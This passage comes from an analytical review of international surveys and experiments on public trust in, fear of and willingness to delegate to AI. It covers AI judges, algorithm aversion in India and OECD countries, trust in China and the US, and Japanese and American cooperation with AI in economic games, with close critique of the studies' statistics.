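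EY's comparison of countries is less useful. It sorts them into three groups, and it chose the "pioneer" group partly by how many people had used AI that acts alone. The groups therefore had to differ on that measure, which was 24% among pioneers and 13% and 11% in the other two. EY also reports that 29% of Australians and 28% of New Zealanders would let AI resolve a customer service problem by itself, compared with 34% across all markets. These differences are small compared with those in the 2023 survey, but Australia and New Zealand are too similar to show the full range across countries.

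It is unclear how many people already let AI handle their money. EY puts the share at 11%, but the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes financial delegation as almost nonexistent, based on a round of its Global Dialogues with more than a thousand participants. Some of EY's respondents may have been thinking of apps that automatically move spare change into savings, which hardly involves a decision.

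According to Chain Store Age, the consulting firm Accenture found that 32% of consumers would let an AI agent make the final choice of what to buy, within limits such as price, as long as they made the payment themselves, but only 9% would let it complete the purchase too. In the Global Dialogues, about eight in ten people wanted AI to ask permission before acting when money, medical matters or family arrangements were at stake, even if this made it slower.

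That wish for control also appears in countries where people seemed keen to delegate. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a forum that Stanford researchers ran with Meta in October 2024 for about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Participants read briefing material, discussed proposals in small groups and questioned experts before giving their views. They were positive about AI agents but wanted control over them, and were less comfortable with an agent completing tasks by itself if they couldn't see what it was doing. They also preferred AI that asks clarifying questions before it answers. India and Saudi Arabia both scored near the top in 2023, so people in high-scoring countries can still want to supervise AI closely.

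A second forum, in November 2025, brought together 503 people from India and the United States. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to those uses if the agent had to get approval before finalising anything. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants in both countries preferred agents tailored to their culture, provided that users chose the settings themselves rather than having the agent infer them from language or location. Meta and other companies that build agents helped organise the forum, although academics and nonprofits checked the briefing material for balance.

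*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026), the newest large comparison of countries, covers machines that take physical control. It uses International Social Survey Programme data from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, who rated from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car and having a robot perform a medical operation on them. If ratings from 0 to 3 count as uncomfortable, 57% were uncomfortable with the car and about half with the operation. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than those in other countries, and people in the Philippines were the least comfortable with both.

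So South Korea is near the top of this ranking but was in the middle of the 2023 one, and neither wealth nor being in Asia predicts the result. A surgeon usually controls today's surgical robots, and people who know this may have been more relaxed about the operation. Fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so some countries may have been surveyed before most people there had ever used a chatbot. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, China and the United Kingdom did not take part, so the survey cannot test most of the extremes of the 2023 ranking.

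## A 20-country survey on fear of AI judges, doctors and managers

For *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about their fear of AI taking over as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. People in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States were the most afraid, and people in Turkey, Japan and China were the least afraid. The researchers proposed that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the traits the job requires. This explanation predicts average fear fairly well but individual fear very badly, and it doesn't account for how much people fear AI judges.

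### Three sets of ratings

Participants came from an online panel, and each national sample was representative of its country by age and gender. The journal received the paper in March 2024, so the responses were collected by then.

Survey participants first read a one-sentence description of each occupation and rated how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good judge, doctor and so on should be. They then watched a one-minute video about AI, with examples such as self-driving cars and Siri, and rated how much of each trait AI could have "at its full potential". Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI working in each occupation. All ratings were on a scale from 0 to 100.

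Participants rated AI only once, not separately for each job, so a person's view of AI can't by itself explain why she fears an AI judge more than an AI journalist. The fear question also didn't repeat the words "at its full potential", so someone could rate a future AI as highly competent, then picture today's chatbot as a judge and give a high fear rating.

### How much countries differ

Average fear across the six jobs was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. The jobs ranked more consistently than the countries did. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17.

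Averages from samples of 500 would differ a little even if people everywhere felt the same. To find out how much, Dong and colleagues built 20 synthetic countries. For each one, they drew 500 answers about each job at random from all participants, regardless of country, so any differences between the synthetic countries are due to chance. They then compared the variance of the national averages, a measure of how widely the averages spread, in the synthetic and real countries.

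| Rating | Variance between synthetic countries | Variance between real countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of AI in a job | 1.0 to 4.2 | 13.2 to 37.1 |
| Traits a job requires | 0.4 to 2.6 | 14.8 to 65.1 |
| Traits AI could have | 0.8 to 3.3 | 31.5 to 120.5 |

The ranges for fear cover the six jobs. The square root of a variance is roughly a typical country's distance from the overall average. That distance is 1 or 2 points for synthetic countries and about 4 to 6 points for real ones. The real differences are clearly too large to be due to chance, but they are modest on a 100-point scale. Countries disagreed more about what AI could be like than about how frightening it is.

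Individuals differ far more than countries do, so nationality is a poor guide to how afraid a particular person is. An average of 500 random answers has one five-hundredth of the variance of single answers, so variances of 1.0 to 4.2 between synthetic countries imply a variance of roughly 500 to 2,100 between people. The largest variance between real countries, 37.1, is less than a tenth of 500.

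The test also can't distinguish fear from response style, since a national habit of choosing high numbers would make a country stand out from the synthetic ones too. Dong and colleagues note that other researchers can investigate this by converting the public data into ranks. The finding about judges is more reliable because such a habit would raise the ratings for all six jobs without changing their order.

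### Counting matched traits

Dong and colleagues tested their explanation by counting, for each person and job, how many of the eight traits AI could have to at least the required degree. Here is an invented participant who rated two jobs.

| Trait | Good judge | Good journalist | AI | Match for judge | Match for journalist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm | 40 | 20 | 30 | No | Yes |
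| Sincere | 85 | 75 | 45 | No | No |
| Tolerant | 70 | 55 | 60 | No | Yes |
| Fair | 95 | 80 | 80 | No | Yes |
| Competent | 90 | 85 | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| Determined | 70 | 80 | 85 | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligent | 90 | 80 | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| Imaginative | 30 | 60 | 50 | Yes | No |

AI matches four of the traits she wants in a judge and six of those she wants in a journalist. Each extra match went with about one point less fear in the survey, so the model predicts that she will fear the AI journalist about two points less than the AI judge. The predicted difference between no matches and all eight is only about eight points.

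The count is crude. AI falls 15 points short of her standard for a judge's fairness and 40 points short for sincerity, but each counts as one failure. The count also gives fairness the same weight as imagination, though fairness matters much more in a judge.

### Why averages and individuals give different answers

Among individuals, the number of matched traits explained about 0.4% of the variance in fear. Dong and colleagues then averaged the matches and fear ratings for each job in each country, and matching explained 40% of the variance in fear across these 120 pairs of averages. They preregistered the individual analysis before collecting data, but they label the country-level model exploratory.

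Averaging alone can produce a jump like this. Suppose that each match lowers fear by exactly one point, that people's match counts typically differ from the average by two, and that everything else in their lives typically moves their fear up or down by 30 points. Matching then explains very little of the variance between individuals:

$$\frac{2^2}{2^2 + 30^2} = \frac{4}{904} \approx 0.4\%$$

Now average over groups of 500 people. The other influences mostly cancel out, and their variance falls from 900 to 900/500 = 1.8. If the groups' average match counts typically differ by one, matching explains much more:

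$$\frac{1^2}{1^2 + 1.8} \approx 36\%$$

The effect of a match on each person hasn't changed.

Averaging is probably only part of the explanation, however. The group averages in this example have a variance of only 2.8, but the real national averages had a variance of at least 13.2 for every job. To explain 40% of that at one point per match, average match counts would typically have to differ by more than two traits out of eight, which seems like a lot for averages of 500 people. More likely, matching is correlated with other things that make some jobs more frightening than others.

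Additional tests by Dong and colleagues support this. When they accounted for some jobs being more frightening in every country, the share explained by matching fell from 40% to 15%. On their own, the traits people required of a job explained 28.5%, while people's ratings of AI's potential explained almost nothing. Perhaps people demand a lot from those who have power over them and are also afraid of giving that power to a machine. The number of matches would then predict fear even if nobody compared a judge's traits with an AI's.

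The model gives each country its own baseline level of fear, so the 40% mostly reflects how well matching explains why people in a country fear some jobs more than others. It is easy to misread as the share of the differences between countries that matching explains. The model does little to explain why Indians are more afraid than Japanese people, and Dong and colleagues found no significant correlation between countries' levels of fear and their wealth or culture.

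The classic warning about such averages is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which analysed data from the 1930 US census. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among individuals but 0.946 among the averages of nine regions. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States (a correlation of 0.118), yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.526, which other researchers later corrected to −0.46). This was because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

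Kuppens and Pollet (2014), in *Mind the level*, give a more recent example. People in poorer countries report more meaning in life on average, but once the analysis includes both national wealth and personal income, people with higher incomes report slightly more meaning. They also warn against treating neighbouring or historically linked countries as independent cases. The fear survey includes five historically linked countries (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand), so it has fewer than 20 independent cases.

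Dong and colleagues tested individuals as well as averages, so they didn't have to infer the individual relationship from the averages, and it had the same direction in both. But the individual relationship is so weak that a company couldn't use it to predict which users would be afraid of an AI doctor. They also didn't measure mistrust of science or worries about jobs, privacy or discrimination, so they can't say whether matching predicts fear once those are accounted for.

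### Judges, and three countries that don't fit

The model substantially underestimates fear of AI judges in most countries. Dong and colleagues conclude that this fear comes largely from something they didn't measure.

The eight traits do not include consistency, but this omission does not seem to explain why the model underestimated fear of AI judges. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* reports an experiment in which people found AI in court more acceptable if the same input always produced the same decision, and also if the AI could empathise with those involved. Since people often associate consistency with machines, leaving out this strength should make the model overestimate their fear.

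A judge's power may be a better explanation. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace*, a press release about the survey, suggests that people fear AI journalists least because readers can decide what to do with an article, while a court ruling leaves people little choice. This would explain why judges and journalists are at opposite ends of the ranking almost everywhere, but the survey had no questions about power or choice, so it is still a guess.

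In China, Japan and Turkey, more matched traits did not go with less fear. Dong and colleagues give these exceptions little weight because a few are to be expected among 20 countries, and each country's pattern rests on only six jobs. But these are also the three countries with the least fear. If the three exceptions were random, the chance of their being those countries would be 1 in 1,140. That figure overstates the evidence, because nobody predicted the pattern in advance, but it makes chance a less convincing explanation. Dong and colleagues suggest that where people have little fear of AI, its traits may no longer be a major concern.

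### Does fear mean refusing an AI judge's authority?

People who fear an AI judge, doctor or manager may still accept its authority, just as many people are afraid of surgery but agree to it when a doctor recommends it. Fear of an AI judge may even depend on its authority, since people would have little reason to fear rulings that everyone ignored. Fear and willingness can also go together, as in India, which ranked near the top for fear in this survey and for willingness to give AI a professional role in the 35-country survey.

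The fear question also doesn't specify whether a human could overrule the AI. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people for their views on decisions about bail, sentencing and arbitration. Some of the decisions came from a human, some from an algorithm, and some from a human who had first looked at what an algorithm recommended. People considered the algorithm less fair than the human, but this gap disappeared when a human had the final say, even if the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. Among Black liberals, the gap only shrank. Many people who object to an AI judge may therefore accept a ruling that an AI had in effect written, as long as a human has the last word. Chen and colleagues warn that courts could use token human review to make a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

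Low fear doesn't imply acceptance. Japan was one of the three least fearful countries, yet Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, found that Japanese people usually preferred human judges. They asked 1,384 people who should decide each of 46 disputes, on a scale from 1 ("definitely AI") to 4 ("definitely human"). The average was 3.06 for a divorce. For a collision between drivers who had run a red light, the dispute where respondents were most open to AI, it was 2.46, just below the midpoint of 2.5. Someone may not fear an AI judge but still think a person would do the job better. The range of answers also suggests that "an AI judge" is too vague a description, since people who would let software settle a traffic case may not want it to decide who gets custody of a child.

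Other studies have asked questions more closely related to authority. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an American study that asked separately how risky AI judges seemed, whether they were permissible, and whether people socially approved of them. People preferred human judges on all three measures, but AI judges received slightly more social approval in cases about fairness. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* describes a survey that asked directly how legitimate a judge's decision-making process was. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey* reports a nationally representative experiment in Kenya in which people considered an AI clerk's influence on rulings no less legitimate than a human clerk's. A clerk only advises the judge, so this result fits the finding that people mind AI in court less when a human decides.

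Dong and colleagues collected one measure relevant to authority in Shirky's sense, which depends on people noticing that others trust a system too. They asked participants how afraid most people in their country were. Participants mostly assumed that others felt as they did, only slightly more afraid, and the share who overestimated their country's average fear ranged from 51% in China to 64% in Nigeria. Offering half the participants in South Korea and the United Kingdom a reward for accurate guesses made no significant difference. If people hesitate to rely on an AI because they think their neighbours wouldn't, some of that hesitation comes from overestimating their neighbours' fear, though participants in China showed almost no tendency to do so.

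## Experiments on taking advice from algorithms in India, China and Western countries

Several smaller studies either gave people advice to follow or specified which human the AI would be competing with. The two surveys that put India near the top, one for willingness and the other for fear, did neither. The smaller studies reached at most a few hundred people per country, mostly online, so they are more useful for learning what changes people's answers than for ranking countries. The three studies of India date from 2022 and 2023, before chatbots became everyday tools, and are best read as a record of attitudes at that time.

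### Being treated as a standard case

"Is algorithm aversion WEIRD?" (Liu, Kirshner and Lim, Journal of Retailing and Consumer Services, 2023) covers two studies in the United States and India. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most of the people psychologists study, including those in the founding experiments on algorithm aversion and appreciation. The paper examines individual differences that might explain aversion, including familiarity with algorithms and a fear known as uniqueness neglect.

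Uniqueness neglect is the worry that an algorithm will overlook what is unusual about you. A marathon runner might expect a program to mistake her very low resting pulse for a heart problem, while her own doctor knows that she runs. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge proposed the idea in 2019, after ten experiments in which people preferred a human to an equally competent AI for medical care. However, seven of the ten experiments could not test how much accuracy mattered, and people preferred the AI when they knew it outperformed the human.

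If people in some countries see themselves as more distinctive than people elsewhere do, this fear could make them more averse to algorithms. But human doctors can also overlook what is unusual about a patient. *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare* reports a survey of 1,068 people in Denmark and France early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Only one in ten chose medical AI over a human physician for an imagined triage before admission to hospital. Those who felt that human physicians neglected their individual circumstances were more willing to adopt the AI. A patient who gets three minutes with an overworked doctor may already feel like a standard case, so whether this fear puts people off AI or attracts them to it could depend on how attentive doctors are in their country.

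Chatbots don't seem to have ended people's aversion to AI in medicine. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust* reports an experiment that used ChatGPT as its example of a diagnostic tool and still found this aversion among Americans recruited online. People who spend more time online tend to be more open to AI, so the aversion may be stronger in the general population.

The effect of nationality is hard to separate from that of familiarity with technology. *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of chatbots in four countries, found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI and quick to adopt new technology rated chatbots higher on all four measures, including likability and trust. Ratings were also higher in India than in the United States, but as in the online polls, part of that gap may reflect the Indian participants' familiarity with technology.

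### Human and AI advisers on a drone mission

In *From OECD to India*, Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023) put people in charge of simulated drones and gave them advice. They used two online marketplaces, recruiting 302 Indians on Mechanical Turk and 351 people from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on Prolific. Almost three quarters of the OECD answers came from Europe and most of the rest from North America.

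Each participant tried either to save as many lives as possible in rescues or to lose as few as possible in defence against terrorism. They faced eight decisions, four with a human expert and four with an AI. Some participants heard a recommendation and then decided, while others saw the expert's decision and could overrule it. Participants had thirty seconds to choose among three options.

These choices had no correct answer. For example, one option might offer a 60% chance of saving ten people and another a 90% chance of saving five. The first saves more people on average (6 against 4.5), but the second is more likely to save somebody. Both experts recommended each type of option half the time and never recommended a clearly bad one.

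Afterwards, participants rated both experts on capacity trust (how reliable and capable each seemed) and moral trust (how sincere and ethical). The averages below follow from Agrawal and colleagues' regressions, before adjustment for age, gender and other characteristics.

| Rating | Indians on the AI | Indians on the human | OECD group on the AI | OECD group on the human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
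| Capacity trust | 5.22 | 5.46 | 5.66 | 5.14 |
| Moral trust | 4.99 | 5.64 | 4.35 | 4.98 |
| Responsibility for the outcome (1 to 7) | 4.49 | 5.10 | 2.60 | 4.30 |

Both groups had more moral trust in the human than in the AI, by almost the same margin, but they differed on competence. The OECD group rated the AI about half a point more capable, while Indians rated the human slightly more capable. Across all the trust questions, Indians therefore trusted the human more than the AI (5.55 against 5.11), while the OECD group trusted the AI slightly more (5.32 against 5.09).

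These effects are small. The disagreement about which expert was more capable accounts for 2.7% of the variance in capacity trust, so many individual Indians will have preferred the AI and many Europeans the human. Agrawal and colleagues also write that Indians had less moral trust in both experts than the OECD group did, but their own regression contradicts this.

The groups differed much more over responsibility. Indians held the AI fairly responsible for the outcome, while the OECD group mostly didn't. Indians also assigned more responsibility to the AI's programmer (4.9 against 3.6) and its seller (4.7 against 3.6), though both groups considered themselves highly responsible. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people in a more collectivist society spread responsibility over everyone who contributed. A habit of choosing high numbers could also produce some of this pattern, but it can't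 explain the ratings of the AI's competence, where the Indian average was lower.

When it came to following the advice, the type of expert made no difference. In both samples, the rates at which people rejected human and AI advice differed by about one percentage point or less, well within the margin of error. This looks like a clean case of people trusting one adviser more and relying on both equally, but the design makes it hard to tell. Someone who ignored all advice and always took the safer option would still have "followed" each expert half the time, because each expert recommended that option half the time. Participants actually followed the advice slightly more than half the time. It's quite possible that neither expert had much influence on anyone, in which case the experiment says little about whose advice Indians or Europeans would follow if they were really listening. (The lives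 were also imaginary. The experiments in which people's choices towards AI cost them money come from Japan and the United States.)

The two samples differed in more than nationality. The Indian participants were on average ten years older than the OECD group, 24% were women compared with 58%, and 81% had studied mathematics compared with 36%. Adjusting for these characteristics barely changed the results. Adjustment cannot account for differences between the two marketplaces, because every Indian participant came from one and everyone else from the other.

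### Why Indian users grant AI authority

A 2022 study seemed to reach the opposite conclusion about India. Its researchers interviewed 32 people and surveyed 459, and 79.2% of the survey respondents indicated that they accepted AI decisions. The researchers described this as "AI authority", meaning that AI has a "legitimized power to influence human actions, without requiring adequate evidence" of what the system can do. This is close to algorithmic authority as defined at the start, but adds that people haven't been given good grounds for it.

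The researchers described four attitudes that make users vulnerable: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. For example, a woman who has faith in her loan app may assume that its refusal to lend to her was justified. If she later learns that the app made a mistake, she may forgive it or assume that she filled in the form wrongly. If the app lent her money last year when no bank would, she may be too grateful to complain.

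Self-blame is the most interesting of the four. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants gave up on a model after seeing it err, but a user who blames herself for the error has no reason to stop relying on the model. Feedback would then do little to correct overreliance, and the researchers warned that tolerating errors on this scale could lead to irreversible harm.

The study had no comparison group outside India, so it can't establish that Indians grant AI more authority than other people do.

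It is also compatible with Agrawal and colleagues' finding that Indians trusted humans more. In the drone simulation, Indians gave the AI 5.22 for capacity trust, which does not suggest that they rejected it, and gave the human 5.46. A person with those views could accept nearly everything an AI decided and still choose a human expert whenever she had the choice.

The simulation supplied a trained expert who was always available and had no reason to favour anyone. In real life, the alternative to an app may be a loan officer who wants a bribe, or a clinic with a day-long queue. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that people's view of the human alternative affects their willingness to accept an algorithm. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* reports four studies with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore, set during the COVID-19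 pandemic. Reminding people of inequality in medical outcomes made them more favourable to letting an algorithm decide. Thinking worse of doctors was enough to cause this change, even if participants' opinion of algorithms did not improve.

The findings on blame are harder to reconcile. Indian users who blame themselves for an AI's errors should hold the AI less responsible, but Agrawal and colleagues' Indian participants held it more responsible than the OECD group did. Perhaps people blame themselves when an app rejects their own form, but blame the AI when its recommendation leads to other people's deaths. The samples may instead explain the difference, since technically confident men on Mechanical Turk have less reason to assume that a mistake was theirs.

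### Low and high stakes in 20 countries

Unlike the Indian studies, *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, 2025) varied how much was at stake in order to compare countries. The 1,921 participants came from 20 countries, were recruited through social media and were 26 years old on average. Another 1,339 people started the survey but didn't finish it. The paper appeared in February 2025 but covers no language models newer than GPT-3 and LaMDA, so most participants had probably never used a chatbot as capable as today's.

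Participants read twelve short scenarios. In six, little was at stake, such as when an algorithm suggested restaurants, clothes or music. In the other six, an algorithm helped a court, screened job applicants, controlled a car's brakes or decided which patients to treat first. For each scenario, participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to trust the system regularly and to recommend it. They also answered 14 multiple-choice questions on statistics.

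People trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high, and the drop was much larger among those who knew more statistics. For scenarios that included a sentence on how the algorithm worked, the model of Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues implies that

$$\text{low-stakes trust} - \text{high-stakes trust} = 0.25 + 1.23 \times s$$

where s is the share of statistics questions a person answered correctly. Someone who got none right would trust the low-stakes systems only a quarter of a point more. For someone who got all 14 right the difference is about one and a half points, on a scale of five. Statistical knowledge goes with more trust in a restaurant app and less trust in hiring software.

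Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues think that people who understand statistics know that a model can be accurate on average and still fail badly in a particular case. That is plausible, but the study didn't assign participants to learn statistics, and people who know statistics differ from others in many ways. The sentences about how the algorithms worked had no overall effect on trust. This may be weak evidence about explanations in general, since participants read, for example, that a restaurant app "relies on clustering learning methods".

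The interaction between stakes and statistical knowledge could help explain why surveys rank countries differently. If people in one country knew more statistics than people in another, and the two countries were otherwise alike, an accurate survey about playlists would show more trust in algorithms in the first country, while an equally accurate survey about courts would show less.

Only three of the estimates for individual countries were statistically significant, all of them negative: Japan (−0.24 points), the United Kingdom (−0.16) and the United States (−0.12). India (+0.01) and Brazil (+0.09), which earlier polls had placed among the most trusting countries, did not differ significantly from the baseline. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues note that the three significant countries are all highly industrialised.

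That pattern deserves little weight. Armenia, the only country without its own estimate, was the baseline, so a significant result means that a country differed from Armenia, not from the world average. Cameroon, Vietnam and the Czech Republic all had lower estimates than the United States, but missed significance because each had only about 40 to 50 participants, while the United States had more than 300. Turkey had only 13. About one of the nineteen comparisons would be expected to pass the usual threshold by chance. The American and British estimates passed it only narrowly, so Japan's is the only one of the three significant results that is clearly more than luck.

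Even taken at face value, the differences between countries are small. Turkey, the highest, scored 0.40 points above Japan, the lowest, on a five-point scale. People who felt one point more familiar with data, algorithms and AI, also on a five-point scale, were 0.55 points more trusting. Men were slightly less trusting than women, the reverse of the pattern in the 35-country survey.

In the high-stakes hiring scenario, the participant is a manager who uses the software to choose whom to interview, so the applicant has the most to lose. People willing to use such a system on others might still object to a company using it on them, and the scenario does not test this. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues concede that choosing a restaurant may matter more in some cultures than in others, and they did not check how participants saw the stakes.

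*Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* surveyed patients in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom about AI in the treatment of life-threatening heart disease. In all three countries, support was comparatively high for AI that predicts a patient's personal risk but low for delegating decisions to algorithms. Patients strongly preferred to make decisions together with their doctors. The three countries are rich neighbours, so patients in India or Egypt might answer differently.

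### Friends, strangers and AI in China and the United States

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that aversion to algorithms is strongest when the human alternative is an expert or somebody close to the user. The human alternative in the drone simulation was an expert. The best cross-country comparison for closeness is *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* by Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026). They surveyed 289 people in China through Credamo, a Chinese survey platform, and 288 in the United States through Prolific. The surveys ran between September 2024 and March 2025, when chatbots were already familiar in both countries.

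Participants rated from 1 to 5 how trustworthy they found various people and two kinds of AI. "Embodied" AI has a physical body, like a robot vacuum cleaner or a drone, and "disembodied" AI is software such as a chatbot.

| Average trust in | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family, familiar relatives and close friends | 4.53 | 4.37 |
| Embodied AI | 4.05 | 3.46 |
| Disembodied AI | 3.87 | 3.26 |
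| Ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Strangers | 2.34 | 2.29 |

Zhang and colleagues found that people in both China and the United States trusted AI more than strangers but less than close family and friends. They measured each gap with Cohen's d, here the average difference between two ratings divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. Values around 0.8 or more usually count as large. Trust in AI was lower than trust in close family and friends by 0.93 in China and 0.97 in the United States, and higher than trust in strangers by 1.44 in China and 0.72 in the United States.

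The countries differ in the middle of the list. Chinese participants clearly trusted software more than ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives (d = 0.77), while Americans trusted software and these people about equally (d = 0.04, not significant). The American result is less reliable because Americans' ratings of ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives were only weakly correlated, so averaging them may not be meaningful.

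Both American and Chinese participants trusted embodied AI more than they trusted strangers and ordinary friends, but less than they trusted those closest to them. Zhang and colleagues had instead expected Americans to trust it about as much as strangers, and Chinese participants to trust it about as much as people they knew.

The table also contains some of the better evidence that people in China really trust AI more. Trust in software was 0.61 points higher there, about two thirds of a standard deviation, but trust in each group of people was almost the same in both countries. If the Chinese participants simply tended to give higher ratings, their ratings of strangers and friends should have been higher too. However, neither sample represents its country, and the two differed in education. About 96% of the Chinese participants had a university degree, compared with 71% of the Americans.

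It's harder to know what people thought they were trusting. Participants answered only one question about each kind of AI, and the examples of embodied AI ranged from household smart speakers to military robots. Tmall Genie, also a smart speaker, was listed as an example of disembodied AI. Trusting a vacuum cleaner to avoid the stairs also has little in common with trusting a chatbot's medical advice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have been unclear. On a longer questionnaire about AI in general, people in both countries also trusted AI less than close family and friends but more than strangers.

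The human comparisons are also incomplete, because people rated strangers in general but not experts they had never met. Someone in Chengdu may trust a chatbot more than a stranger on the bus and less than her sister, but these ratings don't show whether she would trust it more than a pharmacist on a question about her medication. They are therefore compatible with the result from the drone simulation, where Indians trusted a human they had never met more than an AI because he was an expert.

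Zhang and colleagues' results don't suggest that people turn to AI because other people have let them down. In both countries, participants who trusted other people more also trusted AI more, though the correlations were weak. In China, those who had been deceived more often trusted software slightly less. That association disappeared when Zhang and colleagues accounted for how often people used AI, but they could do this for only half of the Chinese sample. Distrust of institutions may work differently, since people can trust their friends and neighbours and still expect the local hospital to treat them badly.

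## How people in Japan and the United States act towards AI

Most of the evidence so far is about what people say. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) compared how people in Japan and the United States played games for money with a human or an AI. Americans took advantage of a cooperative AI much more often than of a cooperative human, while Japanese participants treated the two much more alike. This is evidence about fairness, which is only indirectly related to accepting an AI's authority. Two experiments from 2026 are more relevant, one on emails drafted by AI and one on AI advice about giving to charity.

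### Two games with a machine

In the Trust game, an opener can either stop immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate and let a responder decide how the game ends.

| Opener | Responder | Opener gets | Responder gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops | Has no move | 30 | 30 |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 70 | 70 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 100 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time.

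| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You cooperate** | 70 each | You get 0, the other gets 100 |
| **You defect** | You get 100, the other gets 0 | 30 each |

Defecting earns a player more points whether the other player cooperates (100 instead of 70) or defects (30 instead of 0), but both players end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Players were paid for their points. A responder who defected after the first player cooperated earned 30 more points than by cooperating, worth ¥60 in Japan and about 60 cents in the United States.

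Karpus and colleagues recruited 600 people in Japan through an online job marketplace in the summer of 2021 and compared them with 604 Americans from their earlier study, which used the same instructions in English. Each person played one game, once, and knew whether the other player was a human or an AI. The researchers described the AI as "being developed" to care about outcomes as people do, and set it to cooperate as often as human players in the same role had. Nobody received the AI's winnings.

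### Who exploited the AI

| Share who cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | US, with a human | US, with an AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust game, opener | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, responder | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, responders are the most informative group because they already know that the opener has cooperated, so they can't be defecting out of fear that the other player will. Three quarters of American responders cooperated in return when the opener was human, but only a third did when it was an AI.

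To compare the countries, Karpus and colleagues used odds, the number of people who cooperated for each one who defected. Dividing the odds of cooperating with an AI by the odds of cooperating with a human gives 1 if people treat both alike:

$$\text{United States: } \frac{34/66}{75/25} \approx 0.17 \qquad \text{Japan: } \frac{56/44}{66/34} \approx 0.66$$

The Japanese figure is nearly four times the American one, and a difference that large is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006).

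Earlier experiments had found this readiness to exploit cooperative machines in the United States and Britain, and Karpus and colleagues conclude from the Japanese results that it isn't universal. They have good evidence that it is weaker in Japan, but the abstract's claim that it is absent there is too strong. When the responders are pooled with the Prisoner's Dilemma players who expected cooperation, 61% of Japanese participants cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. That gap wasn't statistically significant, but the researchers calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

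The result also depends mostly on the Trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two countries did not differ significantly in how much they favoured humans. Even the American gap in that game, 49% against 36%, was statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction. It would have narrowly missed significance in a two-sided test.

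Other experiments have found Japanese participants treating machines worse than people. De Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, had 468 Americans and 477 Japanese people play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma for tickets in a $30 lottery. The other player appeared as a face typical of one of the two countries. When the face was foreign, participants cooperated in 41% of rounds with a supposed human and 34% with a machine, and the researchers found no significant difference between Japan and the United States. When the face looked like a compatriot's, the bias against machines disappeared. It also disappeared if a foreign-looking machine smiled after both players had cooperated and showed regret after exploiting the participant. (The "humans" were in fact the same computer script as the machines.)

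In a newer laboratory study at the University of Osaka, *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had participants bargain over 100 points with another participant or with an agent based on a GPT model. The points lost value each time someone rejected an offer. People offered more to humans than to the AI. This result counts against the idea that Japanese people treat humans and AI alike. It is still compatible with Japanese people exploiting machines less than Americans do, because the study had no American group.

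Americans and Europeans don't always treat machines badly. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites three recent papers in which people cooperated less when they knew they faced an AI. But *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes from a wider literature that AI doesn't consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. For example, rewards and punishments can reduce people's bias against partners they believe are machines.

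### Guilt about exploiting a machine

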